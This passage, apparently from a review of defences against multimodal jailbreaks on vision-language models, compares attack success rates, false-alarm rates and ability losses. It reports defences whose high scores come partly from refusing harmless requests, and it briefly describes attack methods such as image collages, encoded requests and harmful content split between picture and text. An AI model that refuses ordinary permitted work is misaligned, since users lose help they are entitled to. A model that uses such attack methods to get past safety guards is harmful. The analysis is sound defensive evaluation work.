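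| Weng and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier marks the answer as harmful | 50.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | Their own | The answer is harmful, fits the request and gives detail | 15.5% |

A defence that lowers the attack success rate to 15% could be excellent compared with one paper's figure for the undefended model and useless compared with another's. Defence rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if their figures for the undefended model also agree.

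### Models that misunderstand the request

A model can withstand an attack because it refuses or because it fails to understand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, separate the two with a conditional attack success rate, which leaves out the inputs that the model misread:

$$\text{CASR}=\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N-N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Suppose a model receives 200 requests written in images, misreads 80 of them and gives 12 harmful answers. Its ASR is 6%, but its CASR, which counts only the 120 requests it read correctly, is 10%. If the model became better at reading images and nothing else changed, it could give more harmful answers. CASR would suit Q-MLLM, whose codebook may blur the writing, and any purifier that alters the image.

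In the benchmark, the phrasing of the request also made more difference to attack success than any other factor, so results from a test with a single phrasing, such as FigStep's, may be a poor guide to results with another. The benchmark combines 272 harmful aims with six phrasings, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed or as text in an image). Wang and colleagues sent the resulting 16,320 inputs to 16 models without added defences. The average success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 also judged the answers and may have rated its own too favourably, but a gap of 76 points is too large for that to be the main cause.

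### When harmful pictures are rare

A low false positive rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful pictures among all those that a service receives. The share of blocked pictures that are really harmful, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{DSR}}{\pi\cdot\text{DSR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a service receives a million pictures and 1,000 of them are harmful. At its published rates, Q-MLLM-7B blocks 759 of the harmful pictures and about 36,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 2% of the people it refuses have sent a harmful picture. The other defences in Zhao and colleagues' comparison have the same problem:

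| Defence | Harmful pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-MLLM-7B | 759 | 35,964 | 47 |
| SafeCLIP | 668 | 31,968 | 48 |
| MLLM-Protector | 533 | 22,977 | 43 |
| LlavaGuard | 491 | 33,966 | 69 |
| ETA | 547 | 45,954 | 84 |
| ECSO | 528 | 106,893 | 202 |

Q-MLLM detects the largest share of harmful images, but its refusals are no more likely to be correct than SafeCLIP's and slightly less likely than MLLM-Protector's. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.6% to below 0.08% for half of its refusals to be correct. Raising the threshold for labelling codes lowered the rate only to 3.0%.

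The same detector could work well on a queue of pictures that users have reported. If one in five of those pictures is harmful, 84% of the detector's alarms are correct. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how common harmful pictures are before deciding whether an FPR is acceptable.

The 3.6% false positive rate also applies only to the test with harmful pictures, since Zhao and colleagues measured it on neutral pictures. They report no such rate for harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so the 98.4% has no corresponding false positive rate.

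### The cost in ordinary ability

Zhao and colleagues claim that Q-MLLM's scores on standard tests fall by less than 5% in relative terms. But on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if certain objects are in a photograph, the average score over the three parts fell by 5.4%, from 83.3 for LLaVA-1.5 to 78.9 for Q-MLLM-7B. On the part with randomly chosen objects, the fall was 7.0%. The ScienceQA score rose.

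Further training on the data used for LLaVA-Next raised Q-MLLM-7B's POPE score to 83.9, slightly above that of LLaVA-1.5, which was not trained on that data. LLaVA-Next-8B, which was, scored 86.5 on POPE and 32.8 on MM-Vet, compared with 84.3 and 30.2 for the retrained Q-MLLM-8B. Quantisation may not explain the whole gap, because the two models also differ in architecture. Without defence rates for the retrained Q-MLLM models, it is also unclear whether they combine the recovered ability with the protection.

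Zhao and colleagues did not run these ability tests on the competing defences, so evidence of how those defences affect ordinary ability has to come from other studies. For example, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) proposes a defence called risk-gated benign injection. On the small Qwen3-VL-2B, it reduced FigStep's success rate from 28.0% to 10.5% and hardly changed the score for ordinary ability. These are the developers' own figures, as are most of those in the table.

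| Defence and model | Test of ordinary ability | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-MLLM-7B, compared with LLaVA-1.5 | POPE | 83.3 | 78.9 | 5.4% |
| Q-MLLM-7B, compared with LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet | 29.2 | 27.9 | 4.5% |
| VLGuard on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet | 32.2 | 30.1 | 6.5% |
| AdaShield's fixed instructions on LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet | 36.8 | 35.2 | 4.3% |
| AdaShield's adaptive instructions on LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet | 36.8 | 36.3 | 1.4% |
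| Robust CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions | 115.5 | 102.4 | 11.3% |
| UniTok retrained at 8/255 | Questions about pictures | 66.9 | 59.1 | 11.7% |
| Benign injection on Qwen3-VL-2B | The developers' utility score | 59.2 | 58.9 | 0.5% |

Adversarially training the image encoder seems to lower benchmark scores the most. The smaller drops mean little, because the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, with no defence, scored 29.2 on MM-Vet in one study and 32.2 in another, a gap larger than most of the drops reported for defences. Q-MLLM's drop of 1.3 points amounts to about three questions.

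General tests also miss many wrongful refusals. Guo and colleagues looked for these in two defences with nearly perfect published results. VLGuard had reduced the FigStep attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 90.4% to 0%, and AdaShield had reduced it on CogVLM from 85.2% to 0%. Guo and colleagues asked the defended models to describe harmless photographs and to answer questions from MM-SafetyBench after removing the harmful content. Both defences made the models refuse many of these requests. Some of the questions made no sense without their original pictures, so the researchers looked mainly at how much the defences increased refusals.

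They conclude that excessive caution explains most of the success of VLGuard and AdaShield. This is plausible for VLGuard, but the evidence is weaker for AdaShield because the near-perfect results came from its adaptive version and the refusals of harmless inputs came from its fixed version. The adaptive version leaves most harmless inputs unchanged, so it should refuse fewer of them.

### Defences against the same attacks

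Jia and colleagues, who do not propose a defence of their own, made the broadest independent comparison. They put 13 external defences around GPT-4o and ran four attacks against each. The attacks were FigStep; CS-DJ, which distracts the model with a collage of other images; MML, which disguises the request so that the model has to decode it; and HIMRD, which divides the harmful content between the picture and the text. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences. QGuard is a separate model that vets requests before they reach GPT-4o.

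| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 25.5% |
| AdaShield, fixed instructions | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| ECSO | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| LlavaGuard | 21.4% | 9.2% | 56.3% | 12.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
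| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The best defence depends on the attack. JailGuard did best against CS-DJ, where it was nearly perfect, but had almost no effect on MML. AdaShield did best against FigStep, the kind of attack it was designed for, but let through more than a third of the MML attacks. Testing a defence against only one attack can therefore mislead developers about how well it works against others.

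QGuard has the lowest average attack success rate and MLLM-Protector the lowest maximum, but neither is clearly the best choice because the results don't include false positive rates. A guard that blocked every disguised or encoded message, including harmless ones, would do very well against MML. The write-up is also inconsistent, because its text reports consistently low rates of about 8% to 21% for the answer filter ShieldLM, while its results table shows 56.3% against MML, almost the same as with no defence.

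Jia and colleagues tested two more defences on LLaVA-1.5. One of them, VLGuard training, reduced FigStep's success rate from 15.5% to 0% and HIMRD's from 20.2% to 1.2%. MML's rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, and they conclude that safety training can create new weaknesses. The rates fit a test of 1,500 requests. If that was the number, successes rose from 10 to 17, which could be due to chance. MML succeeded only 0.7% of the time against the undefended LLaVA-1.5, compared with 56.6% against GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 has much less safety training than GPT-4o, so MML probably failed because the model could not decode the requests.

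Neither this comparison nor the one by Guo and colleagues includes Q-MLLM or adapts an attack to a particular defence. MML and CS-DJ are stronger than FigStep against GPT-4o, but they were not designed to get past QGuard or MLLM-Protector. The low rates for QGuard and MLLM-Protector therefore measure how well they handle unfamiliar attacks, not how well they would handle an attacker who knows which guard is in place.

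Detector rankings have changed in a similar way. *JailDAM* (2025) tested its detector on attacks from FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, and its other data included MM-Vet. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* followed this procedure and took all the harmless inputs from the second version of MM-Vet. JailDAM's AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for GradSafe, 0.805 for HiddenDetect, 0.755 for LlavaGuard and 0.610 for VLGuard. A simple detector that measures only the distance to known harmless examples scored 0.994 after being given 414 MM-Vet questions and no attacks. However, because the harmless inputs all came from one source, this detector may just have recognised MM-Vet's style.
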